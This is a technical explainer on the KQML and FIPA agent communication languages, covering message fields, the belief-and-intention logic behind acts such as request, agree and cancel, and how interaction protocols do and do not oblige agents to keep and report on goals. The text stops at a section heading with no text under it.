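# FIPA agent communication languages and messages that carry goals: what the standard fixes and what it leaves unchecked

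## Why software agents were given a common language

An agent communication language (ACL) is a shared set of message types, with agreed meanings, that software agents use to ask one another for information and action. A software agent is a program that acts on its own and exchanges messages with other such programs. The two main ACLs are KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which dates from the early 1990s, and FIPA-ACL, which the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) made a standard in December 2002. Many messages in both languages carry goals, meaning that one agent asks another to bring something about. Both languages specify in some detail how an agent sends such a message, but researchers have disagreed since the 1990s over whether a language should also specify what happens to the goal afterwards.

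### Programs that do not know one another's code

Labrou and Finin, in *A semantics approach for KQML*, illustrate the need for a common language with an ordinary company. Employees keep calendars on their own computers, one database lists the staff with their offices and phone numbers, and another lists the conference rooms with their capacity and bookings. Someone now wants a system that schedules meetings. The well-known approach is to write a new application that holds all of this information. The alternative is to keep the existing programs and let them query each other, but then each program has to interpret facts that another stores in a different format, and has to ask and answer questions and update its records while it runs.

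Programmers could already make one program use another, for example through a remote procedure call, which runs a named function inside the other program. The caller has to supply the function's name and arguments, which are hard to find out when a different organisation wrote the other program and may rewrite it next month. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) describes how agents instead send a goal, the condition to be achieved, and leave the procedure to the receiver. A scheduling program would request that Room 12 be booked for ten o'clock, and the room program would determine how to book it.

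KQML came out of the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA started around 1990. Its participants divided the problem into layers. One layer dealt with translation between the formal languages in which programs store what they know. Another dealt with ontologies, which are shared sets of terms and definitions that let two programs use a word such as "room" for the same concept. KQML belonged to a further layer, which marks whether content is a question, a statement or a request.

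### Utterances as actions

For that last layer the designers drew on speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed to explain how people do things by speaking. A speaker who says "I order you to shut the door" utters some words, gives an order in uttering them, and, if all goes well, gets the hearer to shut the door. Searle wrote the second act, giving the order, as F(P), where P is the content (the door's being shut) and F is the force with which the speaker puts it forward. The same P can go with a different F, so a speaker can order that the door be shut, state that it is shut, or promise to shut it.

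This separation suits a language for programs because its designers can fix a short list of forces and let each community of programmers write the content in whatever notation it likes. The theory also treats an order as complete once the speaker has given it and the hearer has understood it, whether or not anyone carries it out. This gap between understanding and action is important for messages that contain goals.

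### KQML and its "achieve" message

A KQML message is a list in parentheses. Its first element names the message type, which KQML calls the performative, and the rest consists of labelled values. In an example from Labrou and colleagues, an agent called joe asks a stock server for the price of an IBM share. The performative is "ask-one", the content is a price query with a blank in it, and other fields give the sender, the receiver, the notation of the query and the ontology that defines its terms. The server copies the value of joe's "reply-with" field into the "in-reply-to" field of its answer, so joe can recognise the answer. KQML software ignores the content except to find where it ends, so it can route messages whose content it cannot read.

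Most KQML performatives pass on information, but "achieve" asks the receiver to act. *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) explains it as a request that the receiver "want to try to make" the content true. The paper adds that a receiver could always do so by writing the content into its own database, and that the message makes sense only where the content becomes true through some action in the physical world. In its example, agent A asks agent B to set the torque of motor1 to 5. B does so and then sends a "tell" message to confirm the new value, although "this is not required". Later, A sends "unachieve", which asks B to restore the earlier setting, a value A never knew. B may acknowledge this too, but does not have to.

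The example doesn't specify whether B should set the torque once or hold it at 5 when the load on the motor changes a minute later. If B stays silent, A cannot tell from the messages whether B has succeeded, is still trying or has given up. B can send "sorry" if it has nothing to provide. Before any of this, B will normally have sent an "advertise" message, which commits it to process requests of this kind. But *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, by Labrou and Finin, later gave a formal account of KQML in which processing a message means passing it to the code that handles its type, with no guarantee that the code handles it properly.

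A formal account was needed because the early documentation explained each performative only in ordinary English. In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, Smith and Cohen objected that designers could not be sure they understood a performative as other designers had intended it, and that they had no guidance for adding new message types. For example, in the English description, an agent that sends "tell" states that it believes the content. In Labrou and Finin's formal definition, the sender must also know that the receiver wants to know, so an agent that volunteers a fact misuses the message. Two programmers could easily have built the two versions and each thought the other's agent faulty.

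Labrou and colleagues conceded that by 1999, after eight years of use, different KQML implementations generally could not work together. No official body had approved a fixed version, and there was no agreement on the formal meanings. They attributed the failure less to loose definitions than to a lack of incentive: research groups had little to gain from making their systems compatible, so they had not tried very hard.

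### FIPA and its standard

FIPA was meant to be the official body that KQML lacked. Chiariglione (1997), in *A guided tour to FIPA*, traces the idea to December 1995. A first meeting followed at Imperial College London in April 1996, and a larger one at IBM's research centre in Yorktown, New York, in June. Representatives of five companies signed the founding papers in Geneva on 5 September 1996 (the association's original website gives August). Telecommunications and electronics firms such as British Telecom, Alcatel and Siemens were among the most active early members. The first product was FIPA 97, a set of seven specifications. Chiariglione (1998), in *FIPA 97 specification*, lists the agent communication language second. FIPA replaced its own earlier syntax with KQML's so that KQML systems could switch more easily, but it defined the message types in a formal logic of belief and intention.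 Much of this was designed before it was used, and in the spring of 1998 Labrou and colleagues knew of no published, deployed system that claimed to use FIPA's language.

FIPA's message format specification became a standard on 3 December 2002. A notice dated 15 December 2002 in UMBC AgentWeb's *FIPA agent standards* (2005) reports that FIPA's principal members had voted to promote 23 experimental specifications. FIPA's *Standard Status* rules required developers to have implemented a specification successfully on more than one agent platform before it could advance. In March 2005 the members voted unanimously to join the IEEE Computer Society, part of a large engineering association that issues technical standards, and on 8 June 2005 FIPA became the society's eleventh standards committee. The move did not turn the specifications into IEEE standards, and in July 2012 the committee's chair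 was still appealing for members to help convert them (Huget, 2012). FIPA's home page now describes the organisation as "currently not active", but the specifications remain open to all.

### What a FIPA message contains

FIPA's *ACL Message Structure Specification* (2002) defines a message format with thirteen fields. In the example below, a calendar agent at one firm asks a room agent at another to reserve a room. The values are invented, and the content is in plain English, although a real message would use a formal notation.

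| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| performative | request | the type of act |
| sender | calendar-agent | the agent that performs the act |
| receiver | room-agent | the intended recipient, or several |
| reply-to | front-desk-agent | where later messages in the thread should go, if not to the sender |
| content | reserve Room 12, Thursday 14 May, 10:00 to 11:00 | the object of the act |
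| language | fipa-sl | the formal language of the content |
| encoding | (absent) | how the content is encoded; if absent, the message's envelope supplies this |
| ontology | room-booking | the source of meaning for the terms in the content |
| protocol | fipa-request | the fixed pattern of messages to which this one belongs |
| conversation-id | calendar-agent-0417 | a unique label for the whole exchange |
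| reply-with | booking-1 | a label for the receiver to quote in its answer |
| in-reply-to | (absent) | the label of an earlier message; this one opens the exchange |
| reply-by | Monday 11 May, 17:00 | the latest time at which the sender would like an answer |

Only the performative is mandatory. FIPA expected most messages to have a sender, a receiver and content as well, but an agent may leave out even its own name to remain anonymous. An agent that cannot process a field can reply with a "not-understood" message. FIPA does not guarantee that two systems will interoperate if they leave out fields that they assume the context will supply.

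Five of the thirteen fields control the conversation, and FIPA treated them as important. Its specification warns developers that relying on the formal meanings of messages alone, without an interaction protocol, is "an extremely ambitious undertaking". When a message does name a protocol, the agent that starts the exchange must give it a conversation identifier, and the replies should repeat it. These rules keep the messages of one exchange together, but they do not track a goal that outlasts the exchange or reappears in another.

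No standard field names a goal, who it originated with, or how long the receiver should hold it. The content can describe the desired result, and in the example it does, down to the hour. But if the calendar agent wants the room because a manager asked for it, the sender field still shows only the calendar agent, and the room agent has no standard place to look for the person who could say whether the meeting is still on. The closest field to a duration is "reply-by", but FIPA specifies that it gives the latest time for the next message, not the time by which the whole protocol should end, so it doesn't show how long a goal stands. Developers may add fields with names that begin with "X-", so a firm could create an "X-originator" field. But FIPA gives such fields no meaning, and an agent can comply with the standard without interpreting them in any particular way.

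### Persistence and cross-checking

An agent's goal is persistent if the agent keeps it until the goal is achieved, proves impossible or is withdrawn by whoever set it. Smith and Cohen similarly describe an individual agent's commitment as "a goal that is kept sufficiently long". Suppose the room agent agrees on Monday to reserve Room 12 for Thursday, and plans to enter the booking once the week's cleaning schedule is out. If that goal is persistent, the agent keeps it even if it restarts or a more important customer asks for the same hour.

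Cross-checking means checking whether different agents understand a goal the same way and whether each still holds it. On Wednesday, the calendar agent might ask the room agent which room, day and hour it has in view, and whether it still intends to make the booking. The first question matters because FIPA's definition of the content field leaves interpretation to the receiver and allows an expression that refers to an object to mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver. If the second firm has a Room 12 in each of two buildings, the room agent can hold firmly to its goal all week and still be pursuing the wrong room.

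Finding that two agents' goals match on Monday does not show that either will have the same goal on Thursday. An agent that keeps pursuing its goal may also fail to achieve it. For example, a room agent may keep trying to find a room for a meeting until a burst pipe closes the building, leaving the meeting without a room.

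## How a FIPA message expresses a goal

When a room agent answers "agree" to a calendar agent's request, it tells the calendar agent that it intends to book the room. FIPA (2002) defined its 22 communicative acts in this way, by what each tells the receiver about the sender. A communicative act is what a message does, such as request, inform or agree. The *Communicative Act Library Specification*, a companion to the document that lists the message fields, gives each act a description in English, a formula and an example, and an annex sets out the logic behind the formulas.

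The formulas attribute beliefs and intentions to programs, but FIPA did not mean the logic as a design for building agents. A program may store its goals as explicit data or hold them only "implicitly in the call stack and programming assumptions" of simple Java code. A program that does nothing but book any free room on request can still count as an agent that intends to make bookings.

### Belief, uncertainty, choice, goal and intention

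The logic's three basic attitudes are belief, uncertainty and choice. FIPA builds persistent goals and intentions out of them. In the table, i stands for any agent and p for any statement.

| In words | Symbol | Example for a room agent |
|---|---|---|
| i believes p | Bᵢ p | It believes that Room 12 is free |
| i is unsure of p but thinks it more likely true than false | Uᵢ p | It thinks the meeting will probably go ahead |
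| i wants p to hold (choice) | Cᵢ p | It wants Room 12 to be booked |
| i has p as a persistent goal | PGᵢ p | It goes on wanting the booking until it believes the booking made or impossible |
| i intends to bring p about | Iᵢ p | The same goal also makes it plan and act |

In FIPA's model, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, never believes a contradiction, and always knows what it does and does not believe. This is an idealisation, because no real program works out every consequence of its data. The agent's beliefs can still be false. An agent is uncertain about a proposition p only if it leans towards p without believing it, so an agent with no opinion about p does not count as uncertain.

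FIPA also assumes that agents are never wrong about their own attitudes. For example, an agent i intends something if and only if it believes that it intends it. The formula is φ ⇔ Bᵢ φ, where φ is any statement about one of i's own attitudes. This assumption matters for messages in which an agent reports what it intends.

The logic describes actions with an operator called Done. Done(a, p) means that action a has just taken place and that p was true just before it. Done(a) leaves out the condition. An agent j that intends to perform a therefore has the intention Iⱼ Done(a).

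### Where the persistent goal comes from

The philosopher Michael Bratman treated intentions as partial plans that an agent commits itself to carry out, as Rao and Georgeff explain in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, put part of this idea into logic by specifying when an agent can drop a goal. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write out their definition. In the symbols of the table above, it reads:

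```
PGᵢ p ≡ Cᵢ Later(p) ∧ Bᵢ ¬p ∧ Before(Bᵢ p ∨ Bᵢ □¬p, ¬Cᵢ Later(p))
```

Later(p) means that p is false now but true at some later time, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. Before(q, r) means that if r ever comes true, q comes true first. So i has p as a persistent goal if i wants p to come true later, believes that p is not true yet, and will keep wanting it at least until i believes that p is true or never will be.

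Both conditions for dropping a goal depend on what the agent believes, whether or not those beliefs match the facts. A robot may drop the goal of delivering a box if it wrongly believes it has done so, but it must keep the goal if it never learns that the destination has burned down.

Cohen and Levesque then defined an intention to act as an agent's persistent goal to have performed the action immediately after believing that it was about to perform it. This definition excludes accidents. If a robot that intends to put a box on a shelf knocks it there by accident while turning round, the box ends up in the right place, but the robot has not carried out its intention.

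FIPA adopted these ideas through M. D. Sadek, whose 1991 doctoral thesis at the University of Rennes supplied the logic. FIPA notes that the framework resembles Cohen and Levesque's in many respects, and the slides *Intentionality* also group Sadek's 1992 work with theirs as an attempt to reduce intention to choice. In FIPA's wording, an agent with a persistent goal is "self-committed toward this goal" until it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable, which corresponds to the last part of the formula above. An intention is a persistent goal that makes the agent act, and it triggers planning. The annex has no formula for either notion, and FIPA refers developers to a conference paper by Sadek for the formal definition of intention.

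Rao and Georgeff call an agent "fanatically committed" if it gives up a goal only in these two cases. They contrast this with a relativized commitment, which an agent keeps only while some further condition holds, such as another agent wanting the result. Cohen and Levesque allow for both, and use the relativized kind to describe how one agent's intention can depend on another's. The definition in FIPA's annex covers only the fanatical kind, which is awkward for a language of requests because the agent that asked for something may stop wanting it.

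The original theory has a further weakness, which FIPA's logic seems to share. Creel and colleagues report an objection by the computer scientist Munindar Singh that, under this theory, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent with a persistent goal must believe that the goal is not yet true. But an agent that has just rung a bell believes that it has just rung it, so it cannot now adopt the goal of having rung it. FIPA's annex includes the rule that an agent does not intend what it already believes to be true (Iᵢ φ → ¬Bᵢ φ), and Done refers to an action that has just taken place. Creel and colleagues solve the problem by tying each intended action to an expected outcome, so that a lumberjack's second stroke aims at a deeper cut than the first. FIPA's Done can state a condition before the action but not an outcome after it.

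### From an intention to a message

In FIPA's example of how a sender chooses a message, Harry wants to have a barbecue and needs to know whether it is raining, so he asks Sally. Asking her whether she has bought shares in Acme would be no use, because no answer would tell him about the weather. The result for which a sender chooses an act is the act's rational effect (RE), which in this case is that Sally tells Harry whether it is raining. But Harry cannot assume that she will tell him just because he asked, since she is independent and may be busy.

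Each act also has feasibility preconditions (FPs), which must hold for the sender to perform it properly. Some concern ability, such as the condition that an agent must believe p to assert it sincerely. Others concern relevance. An agent may be able to make a promise, but the promise has no point if the agent believes that the other agent doesn't need it. FIPA links the relevance preconditions to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should give as much information as their hearers need and keep to the subject.

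Five properties connect intentions, acts and observers:

1. If i intends p, and knows acts whose rational effect is p, then i intends that one of those acts be done, unless it has a reason against it: Iᵢ p → Iᵢ Done(a₁ | … | aₙ).
2. If i intends to perform an act, it either believes that the act is feasible or intends to reach that belief: Iᵢ Done(a) → Bᵢ Feasible(a) ∨ Iᵢ Bᵢ Feasible(a).
3. If i intends to perform an act, it intends the act's rational effect: Iᵢ Done(a) → Iᵢ RE(a).
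4. An agent that observes j perform an act believes that j intends the rational effect: Bᵢ(Done(a) ∧ Agent(j, a) → Iⱼ RE(a)).
5. An agent that observes an act believes that the act's preconditions hold, apart from any that refer to time: Bᵢ(Done(a) → FP(a)).

FIPA uses a question about a flight to show how the first two properties work together as a planning method. Agent i intends to know whether the flight from Paris has arrived, and believes that j knows. If j told i the answer, i would know it, so by Property 1 i intends that j do so. By Property 2, i must then consider whether j can tell it, and i believes that j can. But telling is j's action, so i can bring it about only by a request. The rational effect of a request is that the requested action gets done, so Property 1 produces an intention to send one. The request is feasible only if i doesn't know the answer. It doesn't, so i has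 nothing left to plan and asks, "Has the flight from Paris arrived?"

Under Property 3, an agent may not send a request unless it wants the action done. Suppose a maintenance program sends a booking request to a room agent only to check whether that agent is still running. The program misuses the message under FIPA's definitions, because it does not want the room.

Properties 4 and 5 state what an observer may infer if the sender has used the act correctly. FIPA also gives a more exact version of Property 4, in which the observer concludes that the sender intends the observer to recognise the sender's intention. A request is therefore an open attempt to get something done, and a hidden motive is not part of its meaning. FIPA concedes in a footnote that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, and leaves such cases outside the specification.

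### The four primitive acts

FIPA treats four acts as primitive and builds the others from them. In the table, i is the sender and j the receiver. Bifⱼ φ means that j either believes φ or believes its negation, and Uifⱼ φ means that j is unsure but thinks one is more likely than the other.

| Act | Feasibility preconditions | Rational effect |
|---|---|---|
| inform j that φ | Bᵢ φ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼ φ ∨ Uifⱼ φ) | Bⱼ φ |
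| confirm φ to j | Bᵢ φ ∧ Bᵢ Uⱼ φ | Bⱼ φ |
| disconfirm φ to j | Bᵢ ¬φ ∧ Bᵢ(Uⱼ φ ∨ Bⱼ φ) | Bⱼ ¬φ |
| request that j do a | FP(a)[i\j] ∧ Bᵢ Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬Bᵢ Iⱼ Done(a) | Done(a) |

An agent informs another of a statement when it believes the statement and does not think that the other has a view on it. It doesn't have to check first whether the other has one. It confirms a statement that it believes, such as that it is snowing, when it thinks the other considers the statement likely but is not sure. It disconfirms a statement that it thinks the other wrongly believes or suspects, such as that a shark is a mammal. FIPA wrote these preconditions so that no two of the three acts would fit the same situation.

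FIPA gives developers a simplified precondition for inform. In the full theory, the precondition contains an unlimited series of conditions about what i believes that j believes that i believes, and so on. FIPA includes the full version "for completeness only".

The rational effect of a request is an action, whereas that of the other three is a belief. Its first precondition, FP(a)[i\j], consists of whatever the requested action requires of i's state of mind. If i asks j for the arrival time of a flight, i must not already know it. If i asks j to move a box, this precondition normally requires nothing. The second precondition is that i believes j is the agent that would perform the action, and the third is that i does not believe that j already intends to perform it.

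### Two preconditions for one request

The third precondition in the table comes from the main text of FIPA's specification. The annex defines the same act with a different one:

```
Main text:  ¬Bᵢ Iⱼ Done(a)     i does not believe that j intends a
Annex:      Bᵢ ¬PGⱼ Done(a)    i believes that j has no persistent goal of doing a
```

The annex version is stricter, so a request that satisfies it on this point also satisfies the main text. An intention is a kind of persistent goal, so if i believes that j has no such goal, it also believes that j has no such intention. Because i's beliefs are consistent, it cannot also believe that j has the intention.

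The annex forbids some requests that the main text permits. Suppose a calendar agent contacts a room agent at a firm it has never dealt with and has no idea what that agent intends. The main text allows the request, because the calendar agent does not believe that the room agent already intends to make the booking. Under the annex, the calendar agent must first believe that the room agent is not already committed to making the booking. A developer could meet this condition by having the program assume that other agents lack a goal unless it has evidence to the contrary, but FIPA does not prescribe such an assumption. The main text also permits a request, and the annex forbids it, when the calendar agent thinks that the room agent has the goal but has not begun to act on it.

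The receiver's inferences under Property 5 change too. Under the main text, the receiver of a request may conclude only that the sender did not believe the action was already being dealt with, whereas under the annex it may conclude that the sender had formed a belief about the receiver's goals.

FIPA's description of the annex does not make clear which version should prevail. FIPA titles the annex "informative" but requires agents that claim conformity to follow its definitions, and also states that the annex adds nothing to the rest of the document. The same discrepancy appears in query-if and query-ref, the two acts for asking questions, because FIPA defines both as requests for information.

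### Agreeing, accepting, proposing and cancelling

The acts with which agents take on, offer and withdraw goals all reduce to statements about intentions. FIPA defines "agree" as follows:

```
⟨i, agree(j, ⟨i, act⟩, φ)⟩ ≡ ⟨i, inform(j, Iᵢ Done(⟨i, act⟩, φ))⟩
```

An agent sends "agree" to inform another agent that it intends to perform the action, given condition φ. The rational effect is that the receiver believes this. Performing the action is not part of that effect, so "agree" can achieve its purpose even if the sender never acts.

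An agent that agrees with no intention of acting misuses the message. To inform j of its intention, i must believe that it has the intention, and because agents in FIPA's logic are never wrong about their own attitudes, i must actually have it. This also makes an agreement easier to accept than most information. An agent told that it is raining may doubt both the sender's sincerity and its accuracy, but an agent told of the sender's own intention can doubt only the sender's sincerity.

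Because "agree" is a form of inform, its sender must not already think that the receiver has a view on the matter. This precondition fits "agree" badly. Suppose a robot has accepted every order for a year and believes that its scheduler thinks it will probably intend to carry out the next one. By the formal definitions, the robot should then confirm its intention instead of agreeing.

"Accept-proposal" has almost the same formula as "agree". The only difference is in who acts, since the sender informs j that it intends j to perform the action. "Propose" joins the two intentions in a conditional:

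```
⟨i, propose(j, ⟨i, act⟩, φ)⟩ ≡
    ⟨i, inform(j, Iⱼ Done(⟨i, act⟩, φ) → Iᵢ Done(⟨i, act⟩, φ))⟩
```

In FIPA's example, a seller agent proposes to sell 50 boxes of plums to a buyer agent for $5. The proposal informs the buyer that if the buyer intends this sale, the seller intends it too. If the buyer accepts, it informs the seller that it intends the sale. Both agents can then conclude that the seller intends to sell, without a separate "agree" from the seller.

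The conditional is weaker than an ordinary offer. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a seller that believes the buyer does not yet intend the purchase can truthfully assert the conditional without being willing to sell. FIPA's description avoids this by stating that the proposer will adopt the intention once the receiver has communicated its own, but the formula does not include the message or the later time. The formulas also do not settle what happens when the accepting agent adds a condition. For example, FIPA allows an agent to accept an offer to meet at any time on Tuesday on condition that the meeting starts at 11:00. The acceptance then has a different condition from the proposal, and the two formulas do not imply that the proposer intends to meet at 11:00.

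"Cancel" reduces to a disconfirm:

```
⟨i, cancel(j, a)⟩ ≡ ⟨i, disconfirm(j, Iᵢ Done(a))⟩
```

With "cancel", the sender corrects j's belief that the sender still intends action a. FIPA stresses that this is different from asking j to stop, which would take a new request that j could also ignore. If j has already adopted a as its own intention, "cancel" gives j no reason to drop it under the annex's definition, because a is still neither done nor impossible. A sensible developer would make the agent stop anyway, or at least reconsider, but would have to add that rule.

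### The delivery of box017

FIPA illustrates "agree" with two messages about a box. Agent i requests that agent j deliver box017 to location (12, 19), and j agrees but gives the order low priority. In an earlier draft, FIPA (2000) identified i as a job-shop scheduler (a program that assigns work in a factory) and j as a robot.

Before i sends the request, it must believe that j is the agent that would make the delivery and must not believe that j already intends to make it. The content of the request is a single expression:

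```
((action (agent-identifier :name j)
   (deliver box017 (loc 12 19))))
```

Once j has received the message, it may infer that:

- i intends j to deliver box017 to location 12, 19 (Property 4);
- i believes that j is the agent to do it (Property 5);
- i did not believe that j already intended to do it, or, on the annex's version, believed that j had no such goal (Property 5).

Agent i can conclude that it has made a request and, if it assumes that the message arrived, that j knows what it wants. It cannot conclude that j will deliver the box, and it does not know whether j is able to. Agent j does not know why i wants the box moved, so it cannot judge whether location 12, 20 would do as well. The request also names no ontology to define "loc", so if i uses metres from the north wall and j uses shelf numbers, neither can discover the mismatch from this message.

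In its reply, j repeats the action and adds a condition, "(priority order567 low)". From this second message, i may infer that:

- j intends to deliver the box, subject to the condition (Property 5, together with the rule that agents are right about their own intentions);
- j intends i to know this (Property 4);
- j did not think that i already had a view on whether it intended the delivery (Property 5).

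At this point j knows that it has stated its intention, but it cannot be certain that i believes the statement. Agent i cannot learn from either message when the delivery will take place, how many orders come first or whether the attempt will succeed. Because FIPA defines an intention as a persistent goal, i may expect j to keep it until j believes that the box has been delivered or cannot be, but i cannot tell from the message when j might form either belief. Other parts of the standard cover what j must do for i after agreeing.

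The low priority is also a problem because FIPA's description and formula treat it differently. The description treats it as a qualification of the agreement, roughly "I will do it, but other work comes first". The formula makes it a condition that must be true just before the action, so j states an intention to deliver the box at a moment when order567 has low priority. If i then raises the order to high priority, the intention that j reported no longer covers the delivery. A human reader would not take the message that way, but a program that reasoned strictly from the formula might.

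Once i believes that j intends the delivery, i cannot properly repeat the request, because both versions of the precondition rule it out. A reminder must therefore take another form. Asking j whether it still intends the delivery would require content that describes an intention.

### Intentions inside the content

FIPA provides SL, the Semantic Language, for such content. It uses SL both to define the acts and as a notation for what agents write in the content field. A separate document, which FIPA (2001) lists as the *FIPA SL Content Language Specification*, covers the second use. For a time, under its 2001 rules, FIPA also required anyone who proposed a new act to supply a formal model written in SL.

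SL allows attitudes to be nested to any depth. An agent can express that j believes that i intends an action, or that i thinks it likely that j believes this. In the example for "accept-proposal", agent i accepts j's offer to stream a film when a customer is ready, and the condition in the content is that j believes the customer is ready. The film can therefore start before the customer is ready if j mistakenly believes that the customer is.

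Deeply nested formulas are easy to get wrong. FIPA illustrates nesting with the formula Uᵢ Bⱼ Iⱼ Done(a, Bᵢ p), which it explains as i thinking it probable that j believes that *i* intends the action. But the subscript on the intention is j, so the formula describes j's belief about j's own intention. Either the formula or the explanation has the wrong agent. A program that received a formula with the wrong subscript would attribute the goal to the wrong agent, and it would not have the accompanying explanation that lets a human reader notice the discrepancy.

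An agent can also use nested intentions to pass on a goal while keeping track of whose it is. FIPA defines an act called "proxy", in which agent i asks agent j to find suitable agents and send them a message. In the standard form, j becomes the sender and must satisfy the message's preconditions itself. If i wants a third agent k to learn some fact, j has to believe the fact before passing it on. FIPA also describes a weak form, in which j informs k only that i intends to tell k the fact, so j vouches only for i's intention. A calendar agent could likewise tell a room agent that a particular manager intends the room to be booked. The message would then identify the goal's originator, which no standard message field records.

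Agents do not have to use SL. FIPA's examples include a weather report in the programming language Prolog and a request to open a file. The request's content is marked "vb" and reads 'open "db.txt" for input'. It does not name the agent that should act, so the receiver has to infer from the message's other fields that it should open the file.

The choice of content language makes little difference when an agent reports its own intention, because "agree" in the performative field conveys the intention and the content only has to describe the action. But to describe another agent's intention, or ask about one, an agent needs content that can express intentions, which a plain Visual Basic command cannot do. A receiver also needs more than the ability to read SL's grammar. NZDIS's *Simplified FIPA SL grammar*, written for a University of Otago project, covers a superset of SL and is independent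 of any ontology, so software built on it can recognise the structure of a sentence about deliveries without having a definition of a delivery.

With SL, i can put its question about box017 to j. The natural act is query-if, which i would use to ask whether j intends to deliver the box. But FIPA permits query-if only when the sender has no view on the answer, so i cannot properly ask while it still believes what j told it when j agreed, or even thinks it likely.

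## What the standard requires after a goal has been sent

Agent i cannot properly ask agent j whether it still intends to deliver box017, so i has to rely on whatever duties j took on by agreeing. The standard partly covers keeping a goal as well as sending one. An agent that agrees to a delivery reports a persistent goal, and for one type of request FIPA also describes a commitment that lasts until a stated event ends it. However, the standard provides no way for anyone to observe whether an agent has kept its goal.

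### Where persistence appears

An agent sends "request-when" to ask another agent to do something as soon as a condition becomes true. In FIPA's example, agent i asks agent j to notify it as soon as an alarm occurs. The receiver should either refuse or arrange for the action to happen then. Its commitment lasts until the condition becomes true or the requester cancels. If the receiver finds it cannot keep the commitment, it may end it and should then tell the requester with a "refuse" message. The description of an ordinary "request" does not specify how long any commitment lasts or require a receiver that gives up to tell anyone.

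The commitment appears only in the English description. In the formula for "request-when", i informs j that i intends j to act once j comes to believe the condition, but no term represents a commitment by j. According to the description, the commitment ends when the condition becomes true. Taken literally, this means that j's commitment to report an alarm lapses when the alarm goes off, before j has reported it. FIPA can hardly have meant this, but the description doesn't specify exactly when j is free of the task.

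FIPA also doesn't specify how often the receiver must check the condition, or how soon it must act once the condition becomes true. Agents that need either guarantee should negotiate it beforehand. For example, if j has to warn i when a cold store gets too warm, but reads the thermometer only once a week, the food may spoil without j breaking any rule. Until the store gets too warm, i can't tell from j's messages whether j is checking every minute or has deleted the request, because j sends none in either case.

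Two other acts ask for repeated action. With "request-whenever", an agent can ask to be notified each time the price of widgets rises above 50, and FIPA describes the result as a persistent commitment to keep re-evaluating the condition. With "subscribe", an agent asks for the value of something now and whenever it changes. FIPA recommends ending both with "cancel", but admits in a footnote that the formula for "cancel" might not capture this use. In the example under "cancel", the sender quotes its own earlier "request-whenever" message as the cancelled action, so by the formula it announces that it no longer intends to send a message it has already sent.

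For all other requests, an agent that sends "agree" is required to keep its goal only if the "informative" annex binds developers, which is unclear. The annex contains the document's only definition of a persistent goal, and the main text has no general rule that an agent must keep its goal after agreeing. FIPA says readers without a mathematical background can safely skip the annex, but a developer who did so would never come across the rule.

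### What a sender cannot count on

The sender of a request cannot assume that the receiver will comply, even if the request is only to stop doing something. FIPA describes the receiver as "free to ignore" such a request.

FIPA leaves insincere agents out of the specification, so whether a receiver believes a statement depends on its trust in the sender's sincerity and reliability. The standard provides no way to establish either. If agent j agreed to agent i's goal just to end the conversation, j never had the goal, so the rule about keeping goals does not apply to it. Agent i would receive the same "agree" message if j were sincere.

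The only communicative act that every compliant agent must implement is "not-understood", though an agent must follow the definition of any act it implements. Under this rule alone, a developer could build a compliant agent that accepts requests but has no code for "failure" or "cancel".

FIPA also did not supply a test of compliance. It describes conformance testing as showing unambiguously that a program is correct with respect to the formal model, calls this "not a problem which has been solved", and leaves it to further work. A developer can check the format of a message mechanically, but the formal model concerns beliefs and intentions, which a program may have without storing them as explicit data. The annex therefore makes keeping a goal part of correct behaviour without specifying what would count as evidence that a program has kept one.

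### The duty to report a result

Interaction protocols, which are fixed patterns of messages, fill part of this gap. The *Interaction Protocol Library Specification* (FIPA, 2000) organised them into a library and set the requirements for including a pattern. FIPA then made several of them standards, including the *Request Interaction Protocol Specification* (FIPA, 2002), on the same day it standardised the communicative acts.

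Under the request protocol, an initiator sends a request and a participant decides whether to refuse or agree. Once the participant has agreed, it must send one of three reports:

- "failure", if its attempt fails;
- "inform-done", if it has completed the action and only wants to state that;
- "inform-result", if it also has a result to pass on.

This is the standard's clearest requirement that an agent follow through. The messages about box017 name the request protocol, so j must send i a report. Both agents must also put the same conversation identifier on every message, so anyone with access to the message log can see when a conversation contains an agreement but no report.

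The protocol sets no deadline for the report, so the log doesn't show when a missing one becomes a breach. The "reply-by" field limits only the wait for the next message, which after a request is normally the agreement, and the sender sets the time by its own clock. If j has sent nothing for a month, it may still be working on the delivery. It may also leave out the "agree" message, for example when the action is quick enough to finish before the "reply-by" time. Then i first learns of j's decision from the result, and until that arrives, i can't tell whether the robot is on its way or never received the request. When the report arrives, it is only j's statement about what j has done.

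In the contract net protocol, possible participants compete for a task. Suppose i wants box017 delivered as quickly as possible and calls for proposals from six robots. Three offer delivery times, two refuse and one doesn't answer in time, so i accepts the fastest offer. FIPA treats proposals as binding, so the chosen robot "acquires a commitment to perform the task" and must later report completion or failure. This commitment is stronger than the formula for "propose", which only expresses a conditional intention.

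An initiator could wait indefinitely for robots that never answer its call for proposals, so FIPA gave the call a deadline, after which the initiator automatically rejects any proposal. FIPA set no corresponding deadline for the work. An initiator could add one by putting a "reply-by" time on its acceptance, because the next message after an acceptance is the report on the work. But the standard defines this field as the time by which the sender "would like" an answer, and it sets no consequence for missing it.

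In the subscribe protocol, the participant sends a value, then sends the new value each time it changes, until the participant reports a failure or the initiator cancels. If i subscribes to the location of box017 and hears nothing for a week, the box may not have moved, or j may have dropped the subscription. j must report any failure it experiences, but it cannot do so if it has crashed. Regular messages confirming that the subscription is still running would help i distinguish these cases, but the protocol does not include them.

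Some protocols do not require a report. In the propose protocol, the initiator offers to do something and the exchange ends when the other agent accepts or rejects the offer. FIPA expects that the action and a status report would "typically" follow an acceptance, but neither is part of the protocol. A robot that offers to deliver box017 under this protocol therefore does not have to report on the delivery, though it would if it had agreed to the same delivery under the request protocol. Agents can also exchange "request" and "agree" without naming a protocol, in which case neither has to report.

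### How an initiator cancels

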